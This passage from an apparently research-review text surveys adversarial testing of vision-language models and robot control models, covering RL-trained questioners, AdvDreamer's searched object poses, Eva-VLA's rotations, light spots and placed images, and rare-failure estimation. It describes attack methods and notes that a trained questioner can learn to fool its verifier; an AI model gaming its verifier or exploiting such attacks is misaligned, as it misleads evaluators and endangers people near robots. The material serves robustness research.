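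| Reinforcement learning without the two diversity terms | 89.67% | 66.70% | 108 |

Reinforcement learning raised the share of wrong answers by 15 percentage points and the number of skills from 109 to 126. A skill is a category such as "damage detection", assigned automatically and counted only if it had more than 20 questions. The number of skills rose by 16%, though Jain and colleagues describe this in their conclusion as 16% more failures.

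The last row shows why a high failure rate can be misleading. Without the diversity terms, the questioner drew wrong answers two-thirds of the time, but it kept reusing a few successful templates, such as "How many", and covered fewer skills than the untrained questioner. The photographs and the answerer were the same in every row, so the failure rate depends strongly on the questioner.

The same caution applies to comparisons between answerers, because the method adapts its questions to each one and so doesn't give them a common test. Qwen3-VL-8B, a newer and larger model, answered 29.37% of a 3B questioner's questions wrongly and 38.97% of a 7B questioner's. The results do suggest which weaknesses persist. With the 7B questioner, each of the three answerers got at least 55% of the logo-recognition questions wrong. With the 3B questioner, the failure rate at spotting fine differences was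 58.2% for the smallest answerer and 12.2% for Qwen3-VL-8B.

### Errors by the judge

People who checked a sample of Gemini's judgments agreed with it 80% of the time on whether a question was valid and 75% of the time on whether an answer was wrong. Random guessing would match their judgments of the answers about half the time, though Jain and colleagues call the agreement strong. Some of the disagreement may be due to mistakes by these people, who worked through an online crowdsourcing service.

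A judge that is wrong a quarter of the time doesn't necessarily exaggerate the gain from training. Suppose it misjudges a quarter of the right answers and a quarter of the wrong ones. If the true failure rate is $t$, the judge reports

$$0.75\,t+0.25\,(1-t)=0.25+0.5\,t .$$

The true rates would then be about 45% and 14%, compared with the reported 47.58% and 32.20%, so the real gain would be twice the reported one. If the judge had instead marked a right answer wrong in every disagreement, the true rates would be about 23% and 7%, and the gain would stay at 15 points.

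The gain would shrink if the judge made more such mistakes on the trained questioner's questions than on the untrained one's. This is realistic because training rewards the questioner whenever the verifier marks an answer wrong, even if the answer is right, so the questioner can learn to ask questions that confuse the verifier. Using Gemini for the final scores helps, but two VLMs can misread the same detail. Overall agreement can't rule out a difference between the questioners. Having people judge the failure rate for each questioner separately would test for one directly. Jain and colleagues report that their human study confirmed the gains.

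The questions also became less natural with training. One asks which traffic light is immediately to the left of a train and south-west of a stop sign, although compass directions have no clear meaning in a photograph. Later in training, the questioner indirectly described the surfaces of objects instead of naming the objects. Some of these failures may result more from convoluted wording than from problems with vision.

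### Easy questions for the strongest models

The models that answered questions in these experiments had at most 8 billion parameters, and most of the other searches tested models that are now old. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 recent models, including the strongest public ones, on 544 questions that most people find easy. One question is how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them.

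Kelly and colleagues wrote new questions and kept those that at least one of five models got wrong at least once in four tries. They then wrote close variants of each question, which also had to cause at least one error. They removed a question and its variants if fewer than three of four people solved the original, or if a later check found that the question was ambiguous or its answer was wrong. This left 136 families of four questions. Of these 544 questions, 316 include a picture. Most of the pictures came from an image generator, and the rest are photographs, diagrams and screenshots, so the results are only partly about real photographs.

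Each model answered every question six times. The strictest score is the chance that 16 answers, four drawn at random from the six to each of the four questions in a family, are all correct. Occasional errors lower it sharply. If a model gets one question wrong once in six tries and makes no other errors, its score for that family is one-third, because only five of the 15 ways to choose four of that question's six answers avoid the error.

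| Model | Right on a single try | All 16 answers right | All 16 right, maths and symbols | All 16 right, vision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% | 98.3% | 90.2% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3% | 86.9% | 96.0% | 81.7% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 85.8% | 97.5% | 77.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8% | 83.4% | 92.5% | 73.9% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 80.5% | 97.5% | 69.9% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% | 83.3% | 62.4% |
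| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 18.6% | 46.5% | 4.1% |

The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try, but they averaged 86% on the strictest score. Refusals count as errors, which lowered Claude Fable 5.2's strictest score by about 2.5 points.

The best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, tended to fail the same questions every time, so chance explains little of the difference that Kelly and colleagues describe as a lack of reliability. If its errors were spread evenly and at random, a single-try accuracy of 97.8% would give it a strictest score of only about 70%, but it scored 92.4%. Counting the best of four tries raised its accuracy by only 0.1 points. It therefore has about 11 questions that it nearly always gets wrong, which makes those failures easy to reproduce and study. Across all 18 models, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model got wrong on all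 six tries.

Selection also raises the error rates here. Earlier models had missed these questions, so the rates are higher than they would be on a random sample of easy questions. Sixteen of the 18 models came out after Kelly and colleagues had finished collecting questions, so comparing those models with each other is fairer than a comparison that includes the models used for filtering. But a new model may share weaknesses with its predecessor, as the newly trained ResNet-50 did on ImageNet-A.

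The last filters also raised the score of one person working alone on the original questions, from 80.3% to 90.8%. The best models were therefore more accurate on a single try than a person working alone without tools. Nobody measured how often a person would get all 16 answers right.

Claude Fable 5.2 attributed 73% of the wrong answers to errors in visual perception, and Gemini 4 Carbon attributed nearly the same share. The most common errors were misjudging a position, direction or path (31% of all wrong answers) and miscounting objects (23%). These figures mostly describe weaker models, since the five best models gave only about 9% of the wrong answers and the two worst gave a third.

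The scores in the table are better evidence that vision is also the main weakness of strong models. More reasoning doesn't help much with vision. When Gemini 4 Carbon switched from low to high reasoning effort, its strictest score rose from 55.1% to 97.5% on maths and symbols, but only from 66.8% to 69.9% on vision.

The share of errors due to perception varies with the questions. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026), a test of intuitive judgments about pictures, attributes 53% of 8,573 failures to perception and 41% to wrong inferences about things the picture doesn't show directly. When at least five models failed the same task, a median of 80% of them failed for the same reason.

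How often all models fail together also depends on the questions. Kang and colleagues tested eleven strong models on 518 picture questions that at least 85% of people answered correctly. All eleven models solved 261 of them, and only two questions were missed by nine or more models. By contrast, *HumanSightBench* (2026) reports that, before GPT-6 Astra was added, all eight models failed the same 16% of its 2,876 perception questions in each of three runs. For counting, the figure was 61.8%.

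## Physical changes that defeat robots and vision-language models

Existing photographs can't show how a model would answer if the objects in them were positioned differently. Alcorn and colleagues could turn a bus to any angle because they had a 3D model of one. *AdvDreamer Unveils* (Ruan, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes a search that needs only one photograph. Eva-VLA, a related system, applies much the same search to robots. Both use CMA-ES to vary a few physical quantities.

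### Turning an object in a photograph

AdvDreamer varies six numbers: three angles, two for the object's position and one for its size. For a photograph of an ambulance, it works like this:

1. Cut the ambulance out of the photograph and have a diffusion model fill the gap in the background.
2. Use a reconstruction model to estimate the ambulance's full 3D shape from the one visible side.
3. Draw several settings from a Gaussian and render the ambulance with each.
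4. Have another diffusion model put each rendering back into the scene, with suitable shadows.
5. Find the ten pictures to which the tested model gives the lowest probability of "ambulance". Keep the five that look most natural, and move the Gaussian towards their settings.
6. Repeat from line 3, for 15 rounds.

The supplement to the published version, *Advdreamer Unveils* (2025), gives the limits on the object's rotation and size. The object can rotate fully in yaw, but only by up to 20° either way in pitch and 10° in roll. Its size can range from half to one and a half times the original. These limits exclude the overturned buses that Alcorn and colleagues found easily.

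### Why the search needs a naturalness score

The reconstruction model has to infer what the far side of the ambulance looks like, and in some poses it produces a distorted vehicle, which is easy to misclassify. A search that only lowered the probability of the right label would therefore favour the poses that the reconstruction model reconstructs worst, and would find that model's faults instead of the tested model's.

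To prevent this, Ruan and colleagues trained a scorer on more than 100,000 pictures. GPT-4o had rated each one for visual realism and physical plausibility, both on five-point scales from 0 to 4, and volunteers had corrected the ratings. The table shows how the scorer affected a search against OpenCLIP, an openly released version of CLIP.

| Search | OpenCLIP's accuracy | Realism | Plausibility |
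|---|---|---|---|
| Without the scorer | 48.6% | 1.60 | 1.39 |
| With the scorer | 54.0% | 2.52 | 2.57 |

Some of the errors in the first row therefore came from artefacts. Artefacts may also explain some errors in the second row, where the pictures still rate only slightly above the middle of the scale. GPT-4o also supplied the ratings in this table, so the improvement partly reflects how well the scorer learned to predict GPT-4o's ratings. Human ratings are a better check, and on 175 pictures the scorer came within one point of them 67.8% of the time. That is modest agreement, because two ratings drawn uniformly at random from a five-point scale fall within one point of each other 52% of the time.

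### Clean, random and searched poses

Ruan and colleagues compared the original photographs, random changes, and changes found by the search. For the search, they report one figure for the pose at the centre of the final Gaussian and another averaged over ten poses drawn from that Gaussian. Each test used 300 photographs. BLIP-2 is an early vision-language model.

| Model and task | Original | Random | Drawn from the final Gaussian | Centre of the final Gaussian |
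|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCLIP ViT-B/16, naming the object | 98.0% | 62.6% | 54.0% | 18.0% |
| BLIP-2 ViT-G/14, naming the object | 81.0% | 55.7% | 49.1% | 15.7% |
| GPT-4o, answering questions | 75.4% | 56.3% | 50.7% | 50.3% |

These models date from 2024 or earlier, so the figures are a poor guide to current ones.

The random column shows that random changes alone account for 35 points of OpenCLIP's 80-point fall and 19 points of GPT-4o's 25-point fall, so the search added only six points for GPT-4o. Ruan and colleagues couldn't run the search on GPT-4o, so they ran it on CLIP as a surrogate and tested GPT-4o on the resulting pictures.

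The random column may also include errors caused by redrawing the scene. The comparison has no neutral control, which here would be a redrawn picture with the object in its original position. The main results of Song and colleagues also lack a neutral control.

OpenCLIP was right three times as often on poses drawn from the final Gaussian as on the pose at its centre. This may be because the worst poses cover a narrow range, which a slight turn of the object would avoid, or because the Gaussian was still wide after 15 rounds.

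### Reproducing the poses with real objects

If the failures come from the pose and not from the redrawing, turning the real object should cause them too. Ruan and colleagues photographed 12 objects in their normal positions and ran AdvDreamer on the photographs, with OpenCLIP as the tested model. They then turned the objects to match the poses AdvDreamer found and filmed them, which gave 3,807 frames. They also tested LLaVA-1.5 on the same pictures.

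| Test | Normal position | Generated picture | Real object in the same pose |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCLIP, naming the object | 100% | 0% | 51.3% |
| LLaVA-1.5, multiple choice | 83.3% | 25.0% | 33.6% |
| LLaVA-1.5, true or false | 100% | 25.0% | 45.1% |

About half of OpenCLIP's errors disappeared when it was shown pictures of real objects instead of generated ones. Ruan and colleagues attribute the gap to differences between generated and real pictures and to small changes in the camera's settings. Accuracy on the real objects was still far lower in the poses AdvDreamer found than in their normal positions, so some of those poses do cause failures with real objects.

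The 3,807 frames show only 12 objects, and frames of the same object mostly gave the same result, so the effective sample size is closer to 12. OpenCLIP recognised the shoe in every frame and the laptop in 99.5%, but the fire truck in only 1.0%, the trash bin in 0.4% and the water jug in none. The two models also failed on different objects. OpenCLIP was right about the tank in 90.9% of frames, while LLaVA-1.5 chose the right answer in 5.3%. Filming the same 12 objects in random poses would have shown whether the search found poses that cause more failures than random ones.

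Ruan and colleagues combined generated pictures and frames of real objects into MM3DTBench, a benchmark of 215 pictures. GPT-4o named the object correctly in 69.3% of them when given four options and in 47.4% without options. Claude 3 scored 35.8% with options, not far above the 25% expected from guessing, and 24.2% without them. The benchmark has no matching pictures of the same objects in normal positions, so the scores rank models on difficult pictures but don't measure how much of the difficulty comes from the pose.

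### From naming objects to moving them

A vision-language-action model (VLA) controls a robot. It receives a camera picture and an instruction, such as "put the bowl on the plate", and returns seven numbers: three for moving the gripper, three for turning it, and one for opening or closing it. The robot makes this small movement, takes a new picture and repeats the process until it finishes the task or runs out of time.

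Liu, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Eva-VLA*, searched for physical changes that make such robots fail. They used LIBERO, a simulator with four groups of ten tabletop tasks, and made three kinds of change:

- Rotate an important object in the scene.
- Add a spot of light that fades from its centre. The search chooses the position, while the size and brightness stay fixed.
- Put an ordinary image, such as a barcode, on the table. The search chooses where it lies.

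The first version of the search compared the robot's movements with and without the change. If $A_i$ is the $i$th list of seven numbers in the normal scene and $A'_i$ is the list in the altered one, the objective was

$$-\sum_i \cos(A_i, A'_i).$$

The cosine is 1 when the two movements have the same direction and −1 when they are opposite, so the search favoured changes that sent the arm in a different direction. But a different movement may still succeed. If someone turns a mug so that its handle is on the other side, a competent robot has to move differently to grasp it, and this objective would score that correct adjustment as a failure. The revised version therefore adds a reward when the robot fails the task.

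### How much the search adds

In the revised version of the paper, OpenVLA, an open robot model, failed 23.5% of the time in normal scenes, 56.0% with random rotations and 83.0% with the rotations the search found. The first version's figures are almost the same. The table gives the first version's averages for all three kinds of change, and includes OpenVLA-OFT, an improved OpenVLA.

| Model and change | Normal | Random | Searched |
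|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, rotation | 23.5% | 55.7% | 82.6% |
| OpenVLA, light | 23.5% | 38.1% | 62.6% |
| OpenVLA, image on the table | 23.5% | 33.2% | 71.2% |
| OpenVLA-OFT, rotation | 4.7% | 42.0% | 67.6% |
| OpenVLA-OFT, light | 4.7% | 25.6% | 48.2% |
| OpenVLA-OFT, image on the table | 4.7% | 21.2% | 56.6% |

The difference between the normal and random columns measures general fragility, and the difference between the random and searched columns measures the effect of the search. For OpenVLA, random rotation added 32 points and the search added another 27. An image in a random place added only 10 points, but the search added another 38. A magazine left on the table by chance is therefore unlikely to cause a failure, but an opponent who can choose where to put it is dangerous. Rotation can cause failures without an opponent, because people leave objects at all sorts of angles.

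CMA-ES may not have been necessary to get the results in the last column. Each search could try 500 settings, ten in each of 50 rounds, and the first version varied only one angle for rotation and two coordinates for the light or the image. Trying every whole degree from −90° to 90° would take only 181 settings. The random column is an average over random settings, whereas the search looks for the worst ones. Keeping the worst of 500 random settings might remove much of the difference.

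The choice of what to vary can matter more than the search. *LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) changed the brightness, direction, colour and shadows of the lighting in the same simulator, without searching for bad settings. OpenVLA failed 95.6% of the time, far more often than with the worst spot of light that Liu and colleagues found. But OpenVLA-OFT failed only 14.2% of the time, compared with 48.2% with the spot of light.

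Fei and colleagues attribute OpenVLA-OFT's resistance to its second camera, on the robot's wrist, where the view changes less with the lighting. When they blacked out the main camera, three models with wrist cameras still succeeded 43% to 67% of the time. The spot of light found by search may defeat this protection because Liu and colleagues probably added it to the camera's image instead of lighting the simulated scene, since they give its radius as 50 pixels.

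### Whether the robot failed to see

A classifier that mislabels a rotated bus has made a recognition error, but a robot can recognise a bowl perfectly and still drop it. Rotation also changes the task itself, so a person controlling the same arm might fail too. For example, a bottle on its side may roll away from the gripper, and an upside-down bowl can't hold anything.

The first version of Eva-VLA reduced this problem by rotating objects only about the vertical axis, up to 90° in either direction, so they stayed upright on the table. The revised version allows unrestricted rotation about all three axes. The average failure rates barely changed, which is surprising because the wider range includes many poses that look much harder to grasp. Either these poses added little difficulty or the two versions describe similar experiments differently. Either way, the 83.0% can't be read as the rate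 at which OpenVLA misperceives rotated objects.

Even an upright object can be impossible for a robot to reach. In one test in *Structuring Robotic Harnesses Through Adversarial and Collaborative Play* (2026), moving a plate made a robot program fail all three runs, because the software could find no joint angles that put the gripper where the program specified. *Occluding the Solution Space* (2026) describes an attack that deliberately causes such failures by placing obstacles that block the arm's possible paths, which would stop even a robot with perfect vision.

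The light and the image on the table are better tests of vision because neither changes the objects or the arm's reach, so any extra failures must result from changes in the camera's input. The 71.2% for OpenVLA with a well-placed image is therefore stronger evidence of a visual weakness than the higher figure for rotation.

A robot may fail after a visual change even if it still recognises the objects in front of it. Fei and colleagues found that most models could ignore extra objects on the table but failed much more often when the target object was somewhere new. They concluded that the models had memorised where to reach. When they changed an instruction from picking up the alphabet soup to picking up the tomato sauce, the success rate fell almost to zero. The robots tended to carry out the original action, though they may have been able to tell the soup from the sauce.

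Other failures involve no change to the objects. When Fei and colleagues started the arm in a different pose, none of the ten models they tested succeeded more than 50.3% of the time, and π0's success rate fell from 94.2% to 6.6%. *LIBERO-MOR* (2026) reports that delaying the arm's movements cut seven models' success rates to an average of 48% of normal. Guo, Wu and colleagues, in *On Robustness of Vision-Language-Action Model against Multi-Modal Perturbations*, tested 17 kinds of disturbance and found that models were most fragile to those that affected their actions.

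Robot failure rates are also hard to compare with classifier error rates because errors accumulate over a task. Suppose a task has three stages and a change in lighting raises the chance of failing each one from 10% to 30%. The chance of failing the whole task then rises from 27% to 66%. This may partly explain why rotations found by search made OpenVLA fail 97.8% of the time on LIBERO's longest tasks, compared with 46.3% in normal scenes.

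Liu and colleagues also tried the three kinds of change on a real robot arm and reported an average attack success rate of 44.6%. Interpreting this figure would require knowing how often the arm fails in normal scenes and with random changes.

Newer robot models have overcome some of these weaknesses. *StellaVLA* (2026) describes a model that succeeds 85.1% of the time on the altered scenes of *LIBERO-Plus*. Changes to the background and lighting cause it few problems, but when the layout of the objects changed, it did only 0.1 points better than the comparison model. The *LIBERO-Plus* scenes were not chosen by a search, so a search could still find lighting that defeats the model.

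### Checking that the task is still possible

A tester can rule out many impossible tasks before attributing a failure to the model. *MolmoSpaces-CommonSense* (Guru, Argus et al., 2026) kept a simulated scene only if a planning program with privileged information about the scene could complete the task. In these scenes, none of the five robot models succeeded more than 30% of the time on any task. π0.5, a newer model that the revised version of Eva-VLA also tests, picked up an object surrounded by clutter in 14.1% of attempts.

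Guru and colleagues then sorted the failures in a sample of 200 cluttered scenes by what the robot did wrong. Almost all of the fall in success as clutter increased came from the robot reaching for the wrong object. This is much more direct evidence of a perception problem than a failure rate is, although a robot may also reach for the wrong object because it ignores the instruction.

The same filter would suit Eva-VLA. A planner that knows the exact position of every object could attempt each rotated scene that the search finds, and a success would prove that the task was still possible. *Agentic Scaling of Embodied Tasks in Simulation for Synthetic Data Collection* (2026) points out that failing to find a solution doesn't establish that none exists, so a person would need to examine the scenes where both the planner and the model fail.

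## From one failure to a failure rate

A search that returns one picture of an overturned bus that the model gets wrong proves that at least one failing picture exists. How often the model fails in use depends on which pictures it receives, whereas the search selects pictures to find failures. Similarly, if a planner completes a task in an altered scene, this shows that the robot could have succeeded there, but not how often it will meet such a scene. Neither the random nor the searched failure rates of OpenVLA show how often it would fail in a real kitchen.

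### How many random tests it takes

Suppose a classifier gets a share $p$ of pictures wrong. The chance that $n$ random pictures all come out right is $(1-p)^n$, so a tester who wants a 95% chance of meeting at least one failure needs

$$n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)} .$$

This is 299 pictures at a failure rate of 1% and about 3 million at a rate of one in a million. If two classifiers with these rates each see 10 million buses, the first makes about 100,000 errors and the second about ten.

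An optimiser may find an error in either classifier within a few hundred queries. It compares candidates and moves towards those the classifier handles worse, so the number of queries it needs depends mostly on the shape of the objective and much less on how much of the space the errors fill. Finding an error therefore doesn't show which classifier fails on more of the space.

If a model passes all of $n$ random tests, a tester can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below about $3/n$. For the network that made no errors on 20 million random points from two spheres, that limit is about one in 6.7 million, yet a gradient search found errors close to typical points. Measuring a failure rate takes far more tests than setting an upper limit on it. To measure a rate $p$ with a standard error of $p/10$, a tester needs about $100/p$ pictures, which is 10,000 for a rate of 1% and 100 million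 for a rate of one in a million.

### Estimating very rare failures

Webb, Rainforth and colleagues (2018), in *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness*, estimate such rates without waiting for a failure to turn up by chance. Their method, multi-level splitting, relies on the fact that a one-in-a-million event can be broken into six successive events with a chance of one in ten. For a classifier, it works like this:

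1. Draw 10,000 inputs from a chosen distribution and compute the margin in favour of a wrong answer for each.
2. Find the margin that the top tenth of the inputs reach, and make it the current level.
3. Discard the inputs below the level, and copy the others at random until there are 10,000 again.
4. Move each copy by many small random steps, and reject any step that takes its margin below the level.
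5. Repeat from line 2 until the level reaches zero, where the answer becomes wrong.
6. Multiply together the shares of inputs that survived each level.

If a tenth survive each of five levels and 40% survive the last, the estimate is $0.1^5 \times 0.4$, or four in a million.

Webb and colleagues tested splitting on a small network that predicts whether two cars will collide. Formal proofs had already shown that 172 of 500 properties of this network could be violated. Ten billion random samples missed eight of the 172. Splitting found violations of all 172 and correctly reported none for the other 328. Its results also matched those of random sampling on an image classifier with two million parameters, wherever failures were common enough for random sampling to work.

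Splitting is worthwhile only for very rare failures. With 10,000 inputs and 1,000 steps per input, each level takes ten million runs of the network, so a one-in-a-million failure takes about six levels, or 60 million runs. Random sampling would probably find one sooner. For a one-in-a-trillion failure, splitting needs about 120 million runs and random sampling about 3 trillion.

Splitting also has to stop at some point, so it reports a failure rate of zero once the estimate falls below a threshold the tester sets. Webb and colleagues acknowledge that the method may be unsuitable where there is a capable adversary, who could exploit a failure rarer than any threshold. For accidental failures, the weakness is the distribution of image changes being tested. Webb and colleagues drew theirs uniformly from a pixel budget, and no camera produces such noise. Since the method needs only the model's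 scores, a tester could apply it to object poses or camera settings, but would first need measurements of how those vary on real roads.

### From an error rate in noise to the nearest error

For one simple distribution, random noise, the failure rate and the distance to the nearest failure are closely linked. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, start with a classifier whose boundary is flat. Suppose a photograph lies at distance $d$ from the boundary, and Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ changes each of its values. Only the part of the noise that points straight at the boundary matters. That part is a single Gaussian number with standard deviation $\sigma$, however many values the photograph has, and the answer is wrong when it exceeds $d$. If this happens for a share $\mu$ of noisy copies, then

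$$d = -\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu),$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the function from the bound for the two spheres, and is negative for error rates below one half. For $\sigma = 0.1$ and $\mu = 1\%$, the distance is $0.1 \times 2.33$, or 0.23. In a photograph with 150,528 values, a typical noise vector has a length of $0.1\sqrt{150{,}528}$, or 38.8. An error rate of 1% in noise of that size thus puts an error 167 times closer than the noisy copies themselves. This is the $\sqrt d$ advantage of an aligned pattern again, now tied to an error rate.

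The formula also shows how little the distance reveals about the rate.

| Error rate in noise ($\sigma = 0.1$) | Noisy copies needed for a 95% chance of an error | Distance to the nearest error |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 299 | 0.23 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 0.31 |
| One in a million | about 3 million | 0.48 |
| One in a billion | about 3 billion | 0.60 |

Cutting the error rate 10,000-fold only doubles the distance. An attack with an $L_2$ budget of 0.5 would succeed in all of the first three rows.

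Real networks don't have flat boundaries, so Ford and colleagues checked the formula on networks trained on ImageNet and on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. For each test photograph, they found the noise level at which 1% of noisy copies were misclassified, then used PGD to look for the nearest error. Most photographs lay close to the predicted line. The network that deviated most was trained on PGD failures, and its errors were farther away than predicted. PGD can miss the nearest error, so the true distances may be shorter.

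They also drew flat slices of the input space, each passing through a photograph, an error found with noise and an error found with PGD. In the slices they highlight, both errors lay in one connected region with a nearly straight edge. In one of these slices, noise with $\sigma = 0.08$ turned a panda into a miniature poodle 0.1% of the time. The formula predicts a distance of 0.246 to the nearest "poodle", and PGD found one at 0.189. But when any wrong label counted, PGD found an "indri", a kind of lemur, at 0.024. The rate for one wrong label can therefore be a poor guide to the distance to the nearest error of any kind.

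A theorem shows that, for any model, the median distance from a noisy copy to its nearest error is at most $-\sigma\Phi^{-1}(\mu)$. A high error rate in noise therefore means that most noisy copies have an error nearby. The reverse doesn't hold, because a region of errors too thin for random noise to hit could also be very close. The five networks that Ford and colleagues compared with this limit were near it, which suggests that such thin regions weren't the main source of the networks' errors.

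Measuring errors on noisy images can also expose a weak evaluation. Ford and colleagues tested several published defences whose apparent robustness came from gradient masking, and none improved accuracy on noisy images. This test needs no optimiser, so masking can't distort its result.

Even a failure rate measured on noisy images depends on details that seem trivial. An Inception-v3 trained on noisy images was 57% accurate on images with severe noise, but only 10% accurate on them after JPEG compression, a change people can hardly see. A failure rate is only meaningful if the tester states the full distribution of test images, including their file format.

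### Failure rates on groups that people can describe

Gaussian noise is easy to sample, but "buses in snow" has no formula. For such groups, testers look for error slices. A slice is a set of inputs $S$ with something in common that people can describe, and it is an error slice if the model's average loss there is higher than its overall average by more than a chosen amount $\tau$:

$$\mathbb{E}[L \mid x \in S] \;>\; \mathbb{E}[L] + \tau .$$

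If the loss is 1 for an error and 0 otherwise, both sides are failure rates. The images of flies on flowers that Wiles and colleagues found are an error slice in this sense.

AdaVision, a tool by Gao, Ilharco and colleagues, in *Adaptive Testing of Computer Vision Models*, helps a person find error slices among real photographs. For a test of stop signs, it works in rounds:

1. The user types "stop sign", and CLIP retrieves the closest matches from LAION-5B, a collection of five billion pictures with captions.
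2. The tool runs the tested model on them, and the user marks a few results as passes, failures or off topic.
3. The tool blends CLIP's representation of the words with those of up to three marked pictures, preferably failures, and retrieves new pictures near the blend.
4. Small classifiers trained on the user's marks put likely failures at the top of the list.
5. The user marks more pictures and narrows the description, perhaps to "stop sign partly covered by snow".

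GPT-3, a language model, suggests further descriptions to try, based on the ones that have produced the most failures.

Forty people with machine-learning training used AdaVision for 15 to 20 minutes each. They found nearly twice as many failures with it as with a version that searched by description alone. The large classifier ViT-H/14 detected microwaves on kitchen counters that had none, and Google's commercial object detector missed stop signs and bicycles partly covered by snow.

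These counts only record the failures that were found. To measure failure rates, Gao and colleagues took 30 of the descriptions, retrieved pictures for each using only its text, excluded any the users had already seen, and labelled the first 50 that matched. They did the same for descriptions from Domino, which automatically groups a model's errors on ImageNet and writes captions for the groups.

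| Descriptions | Failure rate, ViT-H/14 | Failure rate, ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| "A photo of" the object | 1.3% | 15.7% |
| Domino, one captioning method | 8.6% | 20.4% |
| Domino, another captioning method | 7.3% | 25.5% |
| AdaVision | 28.5% | 56.9% |

The users had tested only ViT-H/14, so the high rate on ResNet-50 shows that the descriptions capture something difficult for both networks. Testing on fresh pictures also guards against the problem with DASH's clusters, which contain only failures. The comparison with Domino is less even, because a person steered AdaVision through billions of pictures, while Domino had only ImageNet's validation set. Domino also often produced nonsense descriptions, such as "a photo of skiing at sandal", which Gao and colleagues left out of the averages.

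The failure rate measured on a slice can differ from the rate in use, because the pictures that CLIP ranks closest to a description are probably its most typical examples rather than a random sample. To work out how much the slice adds to the model's overall failure rate, the tester also needs to know how common the slice is. If 2% of the banana pictures a model receives show a kitchen counter, and the model gets 30% of those wrong, the slice adds 0.6 percentage points to its failure rate on bananas. A slice with a much lower failure rate could cause more errors if it were more common.

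#### Newer searches for slices

Recent methods try to work without the person. In *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness*, Yu, Zou and colleagues (2025) measure how much the pictures in a slice have in common. They link each picture to those that a pretrained network represents most similarly, then count the average number of links inside the slice. Their search maximises this count and the model's loss together. On a benchmark with known slices, 47% to 61% of their method's ten top-ranked pictures belonged to the right slice, depending on the kind of fault, compared with 36% to 53% for Domino and 18% to 29% for PlaneSpot. PlaneSpot came last here but had matched or beaten its rivals in many of the tests by Plumb and colleagues, so the ranking of these tools evidently depends on the benchmark.

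*GH-ESD* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) starts from a description of single objects, such as "bicycle partially occluded by a person". A VLM scores how well each object fits the description, and the method accepts the description only if the tested model's errors become more frequent as the fit improves. This is better evidence than a high error rate in one group, because a description unrelated to the errors should show no such trend. The method rejected "very distant cars" because the trend was inconsistent. There were too few examples of cars heavily hidden by trees to decide.

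The test takes the steepest trend in any stretch of the data, even one with only five objects, so some steep trends could be due to chance. This is less of a concern because a stricter version based on rank correlations did about equally well, even after a correction for testing many descriptions. For object detection, 73% of the method's ten top-ranked objects belonged to the right slice, compared with 63% for the best earlier method. However, the benchmark's creators replaced the detectors' predictions with correct ones everywhere outside the slices that experts described. A real detector also makes errors that fit no description, and these would make the slices harder to find.

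### Features that people don't use

A rate on a slice shows where a model fails, but the remedy depends on the cause. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, propose that pixel attacks work by changing patterns that really do predict the label, although people don't use them. For two classes with labels $y = \pm 1$, a feature $f$ is a number computed from the picture. It is useful if $\mathbb{E}[y f(x)] > 0$, meaning that it tends to agree with the label. It is non-robust if an attacker can reverse the agreement within the budget:

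$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} y f(x+\delta)\Big] < 0 .$$

Ordinary training rewards any useful feature, robust or not.

Their main experiment trains a network on pictures that look mislabelled. They gave each training photograph a random target label, changed its pixels slightly until a classifier predicted that label, and stored it under that label. A photograph of a dog might be labelled "cat", for example. They then trained a new network on the result. A person would learn nothing from such a set, but the new network classified 63.3% of ordinary CIFAR-10 test photographs correctly, where guessing would give 10%. The same experiment on a reduced version of ImageNet gave 87.9%.

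The pictures might have contained a little visible evidence for their new labels. To control for this, a second version assigned new labels by original class, so that all dogs were labeled as cats, for instance. The visible content then consistently pointed to the wrong answer, but accuracy was still 43.7% on CIFAR-10 and 64.4% on the reduced ImageNet. The faint patterns must therefore have carried information that holds for ordinary photographs.

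*Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, a published comment on this work, prompted a debate over whether the relabelled pictures merely let the new network copy the old one. Ilyas and colleagues replied that the result also holds when the two networks have different designs. They also cited *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too* (Nakkiran, 2019), which constructs altered pictures that fool one network but not others. A network trained on those pictures with their wrong labels doesn't learn to classify ordinary ones, so matching the old network's answers isn't enough to produce that learning. Nakkiran's pictures also limit the theory, since they show that some adversarial examples are peculiarities of one classifier. Ilyas and colleagues accept that pixel failures can have other causes.

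Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) found in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* that non-robust features were useful to networks that learn from labels, but much less useful to networks that learn in other ways, such as by filling in hidden parts of pictures. Robust features were useful to both. The non-robust features may therefore be shortcuts for one style of training more than general facts about what cats look like.

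A related explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions, so the directions for different features overlap. An attacker can push many unrelated features a little, and the overlaps add up to a large change in one that matters. Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, showed in small artificial networks that this is enough to cause failures. The attacks that PGD found closely matched the ones they had calculated from the overlaps, and transfer between networks rose from 5% to 98% as the networks' overlaps became more alike. They do not claim that superposition is the only cause. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, argue that it may be the main cause, and that it also explains the relabelling result, because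 the overlapping features are useful.

*Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (Elimadi, 2026) connects the two accounts. Elimadi gave a small network 30 strong features and 70 weak ones, and adversarial training made it drop exactly the 70 weak ones. The set-up made this likely, since the attack's budget was several times the largest value a weak feature could take.

### Telling the explanations apart

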